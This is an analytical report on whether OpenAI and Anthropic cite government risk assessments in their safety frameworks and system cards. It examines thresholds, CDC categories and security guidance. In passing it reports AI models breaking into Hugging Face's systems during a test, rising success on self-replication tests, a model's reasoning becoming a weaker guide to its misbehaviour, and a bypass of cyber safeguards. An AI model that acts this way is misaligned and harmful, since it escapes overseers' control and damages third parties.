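# Do Frontier AI Developers Cite Government Risk Assessments in Their Safety Documents?

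## What counts as a government risk assessment, and when a citation matters

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, a growing number of them have published documents about the severe harms their models might make possible, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Over the same years, governments and expert panels working for them have published their own assessments of these dangers. Checking whether the companies rely on these assessments takes some care, because "government document" covers several different things and a citation can be anything from a courtesy to the reason for a decision.

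The companies publish three main kinds of document. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which severe risks it tracks and what it does when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced one by November 2025, more than double the number at the start of that year. Most of these frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, and models acting autonomously. A system card is released with a particular model and describes the model's tests, their results and its safeguards; Google calls it a model card. A risk report is a periodic document in which a developer argues how much danger its models still pose with safeguards in place.

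### From a threat model to a test

A well-built framework is based on a threat model, which describes who could cause a harm, by what steps, and where an AI model would help. In a simplified case, someone with a little university biology and no laboratory experience wants to produce a dangerous virus. He has to obtain materials, follow a procedure, and work out what to do when it fails. If the developer concludes that such people usually give up at the last step because they have nobody experienced to tell them what went wrong, it should worry far more about the model giving troubleshooting advice than about it giving textbook facts about viruses.

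The developer can use this to write a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which the framework requires further safeguards. Here the threshold might be that the model helps novices complete the procedure substantially more often than an internet search does. The developer can then test whether the model meets the threshold by giving one group of novices the model and another group only the internet, and comparing how often each group completes the procedure.

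The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, contains a study of roughly this kind. Non-experts wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, and those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible set (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) compared with those who had only the internet. The effect is large, but it was measured on written plans. How much a better plan raises the chance of an attack depends on how hard the remaining steps are, and that information can come only from the threat model.

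Many frameworks do not explicitly connect a capability to its effect in the world, as Bengio and colleagues observed, so readers have to guess the level of risk a company will accept from what it does in response, such as restricting access or delaying a release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a different order as established practice, in which an organisation first fixes its criteria for acceptable risk as part of planning, and then identifies risks, analyses them, evaluates them against the criteria and mitigates them. Intelligence services and health authorities know things that an AI company does not about who is trying to acquire a weapon and what has stopped them so far. Official assessments therefore seem to fit best in the part of a company's document that connects a capability to the harm it could cause.

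### Five things that are easily confused

A government risk assessment is a document written by or for a government or intergovernmental body that judges how likely or severe a danger is. The best-known example, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), includes a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it, and its independent writers had full discretion over the content. It still counts because governments asked for the series at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, and British civil servants help to run its secretariat. However, a developer that cites it is citing a scientific panel rather than the judgement of a government body such as a security agency.

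Government guidance describes how organisations should manage risk but does not estimate how large the risk is. The standard American example is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, published in January 2023. It is voluntary and groups risk management under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A company could follow it fully without learning whether a language model makes a nerve agent easier to produce. NIST's companion profile for generative AI, published in July 2024, is closer to an assessment because it describes a dozen risks, including CBRN information, but its purpose is still to suggest actions.

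Official threat lists classify dangerous agents, materials or techniques. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), for instance, sorts potential bioterrorism agents into categories A, B and C, with anthrax and smallpox in category A. The ranking is based on the severity of the threat from each pathogen. A developer that uses the list to decide which questions its model should refuse has relied on government expertise about disease, but not about AI.

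Another kind of government evidence is test results from public bodies that examine models themselves. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It dates from November 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, according to a note in its *Fourth progress report*. Its access to models before release depends on voluntary agreements with the developers, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), began within NIST as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025. It may have changed its name again since then. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) refers to an American partner called the Center for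 Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. This is probably CAISI, since President Trump has ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). When such a body tests a model and the developer publishes the result in a system card, the card contains government evidence about that model, but not a government's view of the danger in general.

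Private consultation is the hardest of the five to study because it may leave no public record. Officials and company staff talk, sometimes about classified matters, and the developer may change a test or delay a release as a result. At most, the developer mentions that it "consulted government experts", without identifying a finding that anyone could look up.

The same body can publish different kinds of document. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests individual models, but its *Trends Report* pools results from many models, and AISI warns readers against using it to compare particular models or developers. AISI's post on best practice is guidance, in which it says it is not seeking to mandate requirements.

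### The assessments a developer could cite

Some official assessments survey many dangers at once. The earliest notable one is *Capabilities and Risks from Frontier AI*, a discussion paper that the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit. It covers harms to society, misuse (including cyberattacks and weapons) and loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The paper reports that experts disagreed about loss of control, and that many thought it very unlikely.

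The first full *International AI Safety Report* followed in January 2025. It covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. On biological risk, it reported that one AI company had raised its own rating of its best model from "low" to "medium". The second edition, published in February 2026, is narrower. It covers only what Bengio and colleagues call emerging risks, those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities: criminal use, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliability, loss of control, and effects on jobs and human autonomy. It also reports that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

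Other assessments cover a single danger. In January 2024, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, in which it judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the following two years. British intelligence analysts use that phrase for a fixed range of probability, so this is a risk assessment in a strict sense. The Centre updated the assessment in May 2025 with *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, noting that the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its exploitation had shrunk to days and that it expected AI to shorten it further.

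The US Department of Homeland Security completed a report on AI and CBRN threats in April 2024 and released it that June. Its main concern is that AI may make it easier for people at every skill level to plan and carry out an attack. That judgement describes a trend and is too general for a developer to use in setting an exact threshold.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute (AISI) is the most quantitative of the group. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) dates it to 18 December 2025 and describes it as the institute's first public overview, drawn from two years of testing. It covers cyber, chemistry and biology, autonomy, loss of control, safeguards and effects on society. Success on AISI's tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself onto other computers, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, though AISI had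 no evidence of models attempting this spontaneously. AISI measures capability and declines to forecast, so the report only narrowly meets the definition of a risk assessment. It qualifies because AISI also draws conclusions about danger, for instance that some of the barriers keeping risky research to trained specialists are eroding.

Two newer documents belong on the list. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* is the first such assessment commissioned by the United Nations, and L'Express' *Rapport de l'ONU sur l'IA* dates it to 1 July 2026. The panel has 40 members, and its co-chairs include Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report. Its remit runs from agriculture to human rights, and it found that methods for evaluating AI are themselves "underdeveloped", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on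 AI wants governments to act*. AISI's latest assessment, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), is narrower. It tracked the properties of models that allow a developer to catch an AI agent misbehaving, and reported in December 2026 that many of them were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

The date of a risk assessment matters a good deal. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which is based on evidence published before December 2025, states that current systems lack the capabilities to pose a loss-of-control risk. A developer that quoted this at the end of 2026 would be citing a judgement about year-old models, and by then the pace of the field had surprised AISI.

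### Four questions to ask of a citation

Given a developer's document and a reference in it to something official, four questions do most of the work:

1. What kind of document is it: an assessment, guidance, a threat list or a tester's result?
2. Where does the citation stand: in a preface or a reading list, or beside a particular threshold, test or safeguard?
3. Does the developer derive a threshold, test or safeguard from it?
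4. Had the developer already made that choice when the document came out?

A citation is operative if the developer bases a named threshold, test or safeguard on the cited document, so that removing the citation would leave that choice unexplained. It is passing if the developer only acknowledges the document. A citation's position in the text can suggest which kind it is but doesn't settle the question, because a footnote to the definition of a threshold can matter more than a paragraph in the introduction praising the document.

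Two invented sentences, about an imaginary developer and government report, illustrate this. The first appears in the introduction to the developer's framework: "Our framework is informed by the Government Assessment of AI and Biological Risk." The report is a risk assessment, so the citation is of the right kind. But it is a passing citation, because a reader can't identify anything in the framework that follows from it. Every threshold and test would be just as well explained without the sentence, and it doesn't refer to any particular choice that could be dated. The sentence may still be true, and the staff may have read the report closely.

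The second sentence reads: "The Government Assessment identifies failed troubleshooting as the main obstacle for untrained attackers, so we have added a test of whether our model helps novices to diagnose failed experiments." It appears in the framework's description of its tests, and the test measures the obstacle identified in the report. Without the citation, a reader would not know why the developer chose troubleshooting over, say, buying materials. Whether the citation is operative now depends only on the dates. If the report appeared in January and the test in June, it is operative. If a system card from the previous autumn already contains the same test, the word "so" is misleading, and the developer has found official support for something it was already doing. That support has some value, since the two parties may have reached the same view separately, but it does not show that the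 report influenced the developer. Even an operative citation explains only the test here. The score at which the developer would add safeguards may have a different source.

Passing citations are also common outside the companies. Ziosi and colleagues cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the general claim that frontier AI poses significant safety risks and for a definition of general-purpose AI, though another source could have supported either one.

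Dates also matter because government assessments draw on evidence from the companies. When Bengio and colleagues wrote that three leading developers had strengthened their safeguards against biological misuse, they cited the companies' own cards for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Claude Opus 4. If one of those companies now cited that passage to justify the same safeguards, it would be citing itself through an official report.

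### Influence that leaves no citation

The absence of a citation does not prove that officials had no effect. Until the end of 2025, most of the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) findings were not available to cite. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that the institute had so far shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. Some material will stay private. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tests to prevent misuse, and a developer that had learned from them could hardly publish them in a system card.

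Companies also see public assessments before they are published. The 2026 International AI Safety Report lists Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI among its industry reviewers. These are eight of the 12 companies that Bengio and colleagues had counted as having safety frameworks; the other four are Amazon, Magic, Nvidia and xAI. Someone at each of the eight has presumably read a draft, whether or not that company's documents mention the report.

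And governments can simply intervene. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* recounts how, on 12 June 2026, the US government barred non-citizens from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Claude Mythos, reportedly after someone found a way round Fable's safeguards against cyber misuse. Anthropic suspended access for everybody. When it announced on 30 June that the restrictions were gone, it said it had worked closely with the government on a system to detect and block such attempts. Here a safeguard owes a great deal to officials and, as far as the public account goes, nothing to a published risk assessment. (Some jurisdictions also oblige developers to take official sources into account, which is a different route again.)

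A threshold that resembles a government's concern did not necessarily come from the government. Developers and official panels read much of the same research and often consult the same specialists, so they can arrive at similar concerns independently. If a framework cites no official sources, an outsider cannot trace its choices to a government's judgement, but officials may still have shaped them. Finding out whether they did would require drafts, correspondence or testimony from someone involved.

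## OpenAI's frameworks and system cards

OpenAI works under two published safety frameworks. It introduced the older one, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023 and called it a "living document" (OpenAI, 2023). Version 2 is dated 15 April 2025 and appears to be the latest (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI uses it to track biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. Each area has a High threshold, at which a model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical threshold, at which it also needs them during development. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

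OpenAI's newer document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, explains how the company complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its bar for severe harm is far lower than the Preparedness Framework's, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, figures that come from legislation. For CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, its upper risk tiers repeat the Preparedness Framework's April 2025 thresholds almost word for word. When OpenAI (2026) announced the new document, it still called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

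### The government sources in each framework

OpenAI refers to seven kinds of government source in the two documents.

| Government source | Kind | Risk | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government; in 2026 also the European Commission and other agencies | Consultation | All | Section on choosing which risks to track | Section on identifying risks |
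| CDC "Class A" agents | Threat list | Biological | Critical threshold and the harm behind it | Tier 3 for CBRN |
| National security officials | Consultation | Nuclear and radiological | Research categories | Text before the CBRN tiers |
| NIST security publications and FedRAMP | Guidance | Theft or misuse of models | Appendix on security | Absent |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Guidance | None in particular | Absent | Introduction |
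| Florida and California bills on labelling AI content | Legislation | Persuasion | Note on why OpenAI stopped tracking it | Absent |
| California's Act, the EU AI Act and its code | Law | All | Absent | Introduction and throughout |

None of these is a government risk assessment, and OpenAI cites no such assessment in either framework. It could have cited the British discussion paper, the National Cyber Security Centre's forecast, the Department of Homeland Security's report or the first full International AI Safety Report, which were all public by April 2025. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report was public by May 2026.

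The gap is easiest to see in cybersecurity. A model reaches the High threshold if it removes bottlenecks that now limit the scale of attacks, for instance by finding and exploiting useful software flaws automatically. OpenAI explains that such a model could upset the balance between attackers and defenders by increasing the volume of attacks. The National Cyber Security Centre had made a formal judgement on the volume of attacks 15 months earlier, which OpenAI could have cited in a footnote. A similar citation is harder to imagine for AI self-improvement, because OpenAI measures that risk against its own past work, and no public body could have supplied those baselines. The High threshold is an effect equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. One of the two tests for the Critical threshold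 is whether AI can produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that comparable progress took in 2024.

The security guidance has a more practical role. NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of controls for protecting information systems, and FedRAMP is the programme through which US agencies approve cloud services. OpenAI writes that its practices "align with" both, alongside two private standards, and then lists what it requires for High-capability models, such as multi-factor authentication and independent audits. It doesn't match any item on its list to a numbered NIST control. Because the standards cover general computer security, they don't include an assessment of how much damage a stolen model could do.

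In the Preparedness Framework OpenAI does credit outside sources for particular choices, but the ones it names are competitors. It tracks a capability only if the resulting harm meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the AI capability to the harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can track the capability closely.
- **Severe:** a plausible threat model ends in severe harm.
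- **Net new:** nobody could have achieved the outcome at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** the damage comes at once, or nothing feasible can prevent it once the event has happened.

OpenAI says in a footnote to these criteria that Meta's Frontier AI Framework partly informed them. In another footnote, it relates its two main internal documents, the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report, to Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy, but it uses the weaker word "parallels" and so may not be claiming that it took the idea from Anthropic. The Meta footnote does identify the source of a specific choice at the point where OpenAI makes it, and OpenAI gives no government assessment a similar footnote.

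### The sentence about NIST

In the introduction to the 2026 document, OpenAI describes its approach as "informed by emerging national and international AI risk management standards" and gives ISO 42001, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and frontier safety laws as examples. In the next sentence, it credits METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for its proposal for Responsible Scaling Policies. Of these sources, only the NIST framework and the laws come from governments. ISO 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems, comes from the International Organization for Standardization, which is not a government body.

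OpenAI cites the NIST framework, which is guidance, only in passing. The one reference is in the introduction, far from the tiers and the safeguards, and nothing later in the document depends on it. OpenAI never mentions the four functions into which NIST divides risk management, and instead uses the headings of the EU code (identification, analysis, acceptance determination). The thresholds that OpenAI carried over to the 2026 document come from its Preparedness Framework, which doesn't mention the NIST framework. Influence is still possible, since NIST published its framework in January 2023, before OpenAI had one.

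OpenAI's reference to laws has more substance, most clearly in the case of persuasion. The first version of the Preparedness Framework had a Critical threshold for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, arguing that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. The blogger thezvi found this unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreeing that society has to respond but not that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. Thirteen months later, harmful manipulation was one of the four risks in the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI had not obviously changed its mind, since it still wrote that monitoring after release may suit these risks better than testing before it. But the law had changed, and the EU code names harmful manipulation among the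 risks that developers must assess. OpenAI almost certainly added the category because of the code, which is a government document that sets rules rather than assessing the danger.

### What "feedback" from the US government can mean

OpenAI uses what it calls a holistic risk assessment to decide which risks to track. The assessment draws on OpenAI's own research and, "where appropriate", on feedback from academics, independent experts, industry bodies, and "the U.S. government and its partners". The 2026 document repeats this passage and adds the European Commission and other government agencies to the list.

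Readers can confirm that OpenAI makes this statement, that it covers every risk in the framework, and that the list of governments grew after OpenAI began writing for European regulators. They can check very little else, because OpenAI doesn't name an agency or official, give a date, or connect any feedback to a threshold. The phrase "where appropriate" also lets OpenAI decide when to ask. The statement would be true whether officials had redrafted the biological thresholds line by line or one of them had sent a few comments on an early draft.

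In the change log for version 2, OpenAI lists 12 changes and explains many of them, but attributes none to a government. In a separate passage on what shaped the revision, it mentions its threat modelling, its work on tests, external consultations, publications by outside researchers and other companies' frameworks. The external consultations may have included officials, but OpenAI does not list government publications.

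OpenAI also promises to publish, with each major release, any context that was decisive in the decision to deploy. If an agency's advice had been decisive, a reader might expect to find it in the system card. However, OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise these disclosures for safety or intellectual property reasons, and advice about weapons would be an obvious candidate. The lack of a named agency is therefore weak evidence about whether an agency's advice was decisive. OpenAI could improve on this by publishing just the agency's name, the month and the risk discussed, which would let an outsider ask the agency about it without exposing anything secret.

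### A threshold defined by a CDC category

The best candidate for an operative citation is in the biological thresholds. At the High level, a model gives meaningful help to "novices" (people with basic relevant training) in making known biological or chemical threats, compared with what they could have done using the tools of 2021. OpenAI cites nothing official for this. A model can reach the Critical level in either of two ways:

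- It enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, "comparable to a novel CDC Class A biological agent".
- With the right tools and equipment, it completes the whole process of engineering or synthesising a "regulated or novel" biological threat without human intervention.

OpenAI says it would halt further development at this level until it has specified adequate safeguards. It repeats both conditions, including the CDC reference, as Tier 3 of the 2026 document.

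The CDC's term is Category A, not Class A. The agency created the categories around 2000 so that health authorities would know which agents to prepare for first. Category A agents are easy to disseminate or pass from person to person, kill a large share of their victims, could have a major effect on public health, might cause panic and social disruption, and require special preparation. Six diseases qualify: anthrax, botulism, plague, smallpox, tularaemia, and the viral haemorrhagic fevers, such as Ebola. Category B agents are somewhat harder to spread and kill fewer people.

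The CDC reference gives "highly dangerous" a meaning that OpenAI did not invent. If a model helped an expert design a new germ, one resembling smallpox would clearly qualify, while one about as deadly as ordinary food poisoning would clearly not. Without the reference, readers would have to guess where OpenAI draws the line between those two cases.

The comparison is imprecise, though. OpenAI summarises the category as "high mortality, ease of transmission", which covers only part of the CDC's definition. Anthrax and botulism do not normally spread from person to person. They are in Category A because an attacker could disseminate them, which the CDC treats as an alternative to contagion. A new agent as lethal as anthrax, and no more contagious, should therefore reach the Critical threshold under the CDC's definition but might not under OpenAI's summary. OpenAI's warning of "millions of deaths"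 suggests that it had something contagious in mind. The reference is also only an example ("e.g."), so OpenAI could count other agents.

A more basic limit is that the CDC classified known diseases, using what doctors had learned from past outbreaks, so a novel agent cannot be on the list. Someone would have to estimate how deadly and transmissible it would be, since no responsible developer would make it to find out. The CDC's criteria also don't address the part of the threshold that concerns AI. If a model helps an experienced microbiologist develop a new pathogen, the criteria can help decide whether the pathogen is dangerous enough. They can't show how much the model contributed, whether the scientist would have managed without it, or what test score should count as evidence that a model can do this. For that, OpenAI relies on what it calls indicative thresholds, which are levels of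 test performance that it sets in advance and doesn't publish in the framework.

The word "regulated" in the other condition raises a similar problem. It must refer to a government's official list, but OpenAI doesn't identify which one. This is most likely the US list of select agents, which the CDC and the Department of Agriculture administer together. A reader in another country could reasonably apply a different list.

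OpenAI's threshold relies on the CDC's categories for one element, the severity of the harm. The categories predate the threshold, so the influence can only have run from the CDC to OpenAI. The "enable an expert" element, which makes this a threshold for an AI model, has no official source.

### The five stages in OpenAI's biological tests

As an example of its testing, OpenAI describes biology tests that examine whether a model can supply critical and sensitive information at "the five stages of the biological threat creation process": ideation (planning the attack), acquisition (obtaining what is needed), magnification (producing enough of the agent), formulation (preparing it for use) and release. OpenAI credits unnamed "domain experts" with developing the tests, which include questions on troubleshooting laboratory work.

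The definite article makes the scheme sound established, but OpenAI gives no source for it in the framework. The scheme is older than version 2, since *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) had already divided the process in the same way. OpenAI developed the tasks for that study with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy that had also worked for the US government, so the stages could have an official origin, though OpenAI doesn't name one. In the 2026 document, OpenAI describes a model that carries out a "design-acquisition-production-deployment pipeline", which has four steps instead of five, and again gives no source. If OpenAI were following a government's account of how such attacks proceed, it would probably have kept to one version.

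The scheme's origin shapes what OpenAI looks for. Dividing an attack into stages ensures that no part of it goes untested, but it doesn't show which stage stops most people who try. Official knowledge of real plots would help most in identifying that stage. OpenAI's frameworks contain no official judgement about which stage is hardest and don't specify how much weight each stage gets.

### Why OpenAI has no nuclear threshold

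Nuclear and radiological weapons are the one subject on which OpenAI says it needs the government. In version 2 it moved them from its tracked categories to its "research categories", which cover capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the five criteria. According to OpenAI, basic facts about weapon design are public, but the expertise needed to build a working weapon is extensive and classified. It also cites physical barriers, including access to fissile material and specialised equipment. It concludes that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context".

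Secrecy does make this risk hard to test. To check whether a model gives correct help with a weapon design, an examiner has to know the correct answer, which is often a state secret. A company without cleared staff can only test whether the model refuses, and OpenAI writes that it runs such tests. The risk presumably fails the "measurable" criterion, although OpenAI doesn't specify which of the five criteria it fails.

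The point about physical barriers, by contrast, is a claim about how likely an attack is, and officials have published views on that subject. The Department of Homeland Security's report on AI and CBRN threats had been public for ten months when version 2 appeared. OpenAI may well be right that fissile material is a bigger obstacle than knowledge, and many specialists would agree, but it offers this as its own opinion. The argument is also weaker for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and so need no fissile material. OpenAI responds that nuclear risks are probably much more severe and therefore come first in its research.

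Instead of setting a threshold, OpenAI promises to strengthen its safeguards "in consultation with appropriate US government actors" if a model could meaningfully help to create a radiological threat, or speed up access to a nuclear one without detection. The Frontier Governance Framework keeps the explanation nearly unchanged, but refers to "national security stakeholders" without the word "US". It covers CBRN risks by name, but its two upper tiers describe only biological and chemical threats. Readers therefore can't tell what level of nuclear capability would lead OpenAI to act, or whether the consultation has taken place.

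### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical cyber threshold

System cards show which evidence OpenAI relies on to classify a specific model. The most consequential case so far is GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, given suitable tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

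OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could no longer rule out Critical capability. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, citing internal evaluations from the preceding few days and "expert assessments". The experts may have included government officials, but no government publication could have settled what one unreleased model could do that week. An official assessment could have helped earlier, when OpenAI was deciding how capable a model must be to count as Critical.

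OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026 and added to it until the end of that month. The chapters on robustness, health, hallucinations and alignment cite no government risk assessment. Their government evidence consists of results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested Astra's behaviour in simulated cybersecurity exercises and AI safety research. These chapters are mostly about how the model behaves, and the results for biological and cyber capability come later in the card, so the lack of a citation here is little evidence of how OpenAI judges those two dangers.

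The card gives more detail on why OpenAI adopted its new safeguards for Astra. It attributes the stricter controls on training and testing to an incident in July, when OpenAI models undergoing a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It attributes the further measures, such as encrypting stored copies of the model, to OpenAI's own finding that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI also limited access, writing in a post before the release that Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities would go first to a group of testers. The incident and OpenAI's finding are enough to explain these measures without a published assessment of cyber risk.

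OpenAI reported in September 2026 that Astra's written reasoning was a less reliable guide to its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. AISI published its assessment of this problem across the field in December, so OpenAI could not have cited it. OpenAI did refer to AISI's tests of how much Astra can do without writing down its reasoning. A later OpenAI card may cite the December assessment as a reason for closer monitoring, but OpenAI had already extended its monitoring of Astra by September.

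OpenAI has since classified another model as Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI released the model to selected customers on 5 November 2026. According to OpenAI, its researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, rated as high severity. OpenAI also says the model helped to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel. Mozilla's rating is outside confirmation that particular flaws are serious, which a general risk assessment cannot provide, but it doesn't establish how likely anyone is to use such a model for an attack.

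These events have also left the Preparedness Framework out of date. In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached a Critical level. In August 2026, with Astra close to release, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says a broader approach is needed because of the Hugging Face incident, the early evidence about Astra and rapid progress in OpenAI's own research. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework for its new practices, which include making a structured argument about risk before a training run continues. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described these safety cases as part of the company's process. OpenAI's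 August post says the company intends to involve "external organizations" as the approach develops, but does not say whether any of them will be government bodies.

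## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, risk reports and system cards

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, three months before OpenAI's first framework. The versions most relevant here are 2.1 and 2.2, from March and May 2025; 3.0, a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026; and 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and appears to be the latest. Anthropic cited several government documents in 2025, but none was a risk assessment, and it dropped nearly all of them in the rewrite.

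### Commitments and security guidance in 2025

Anthropic built the 2025 policy around graded sets of safeguards called AI Safety Level (ASL) Standards. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), ASL-2 is the default. ASL-3 adds stronger protection against misuse and against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A model needs more than the default if it reaches one of four capability thresholds:

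- CBRN-3: it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use CBRN weapons.
- CBRN-4: it can substantially improve the weapons work of a moderately resourced state programme.
- AI R&D-4: it can do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works remotely.
- AI R&D-5: it can dramatically speed up the growth of AI capabilities.

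Anthropic also kept a list of capabilities that it was still investigating and had set no threshold for. Cyber operations was the only entry.

The policy mentions the government documents in two places. In a note to the introduction, Anthropic writes that it designed the policy in the spirit of METR's proposal and of "emerging government policy proposals in the UK, EU, and US", which it doesn't name. It adds that the policy helps satisfy the voluntary commitments it made to the White House in 2023 and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024. The White House commitments came two months before the first version of the policy, so they may be part of the reason Anthropic has one, but they can't explain where Anthropic set any of the thresholds.

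The other place is the ASL-3 Security Standard, which requires Anthropic to align "where appropriate" with existing guidance on protecting model weights. Its examples include *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which security agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued jointly in April 2024. They also include two NIST publications, the Secure Software Development Framework and the catalogue of controls that OpenAI cites. Of the policy's citations, these come closest to having practical effect, because following the guidance is part of the safeguard and an auditor could compare Anthropic's practice with the documents. But Anthropic lists eight sources, public and private, without tying a particular control to any of them. The standard also gives no source for its most specific figure, that roughly 5–10% of employees should work on security or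 related tasks.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) contains the same acknowledgements. In its public version history, Anthropic describes version 2.2 as a minor revision to one footnote that specifies which insiders the security standard covers. The two versions should therefore have the same government sources.

Anthropic explains in general terms, in both versions, how it chose which dangers to cover. It relied on commissioned research reports, domain experts, forecasters, public research, internal discussions, and conversations with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It doesn't list governments, although OpenAI names the US government in its equivalent passage. Some of the experts may have been officials, and the "public research" could include an official assessment, but a reader can't trace any threshold to one.

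Anthropic mostly mentions governments as recipients of information. It promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed more than ASL-2 protection, and it planned to share a confidential list of worrying CBRN capabilities with AI safety institutes. The institutes could have suggested changes to the list, but the policy would not show this.

### What the 2026 rewrite left out

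Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic declines to commit to the recommendations unilaterally. The policy again has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones. The third covers sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and the fourth covers automated research.

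Anthropic cites no government risk assessment for any of them, or anywhere else in the policy, including the footnotes and appendices. The policy no longer mentions the White House and Seoul commitments, the joint security guidance or the NIST publications. The only official document it still cites is SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, which Anthropic names in a footnote to explain that it does not use a statutory definition of "catastrophic risk". For security, it refers to a level devised by RAND, a private research organisation. The policy also no longer promises to notify the US government, though Anthropic now plans to identify the most concerning routes to new chemical and biological weapons and share them with policymakers.

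Anthropic also dropped two subjects. The 2025 policy covered nuclear and radiological weapons and kept cyber operations under investigation, but version 3.0 has no threshold for either. Anthropic gives no reason in the policy or the post announcing it. It could have cited official sources, such as the National Cyber Security Centre's forecasts, to help justify these decisions.

The post, by Anthropic (2026), does explain the rest of the rewrite. The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other developers and governments to act. Instead it reached what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes were not strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous,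 partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. It concluded that its own uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking others to act.

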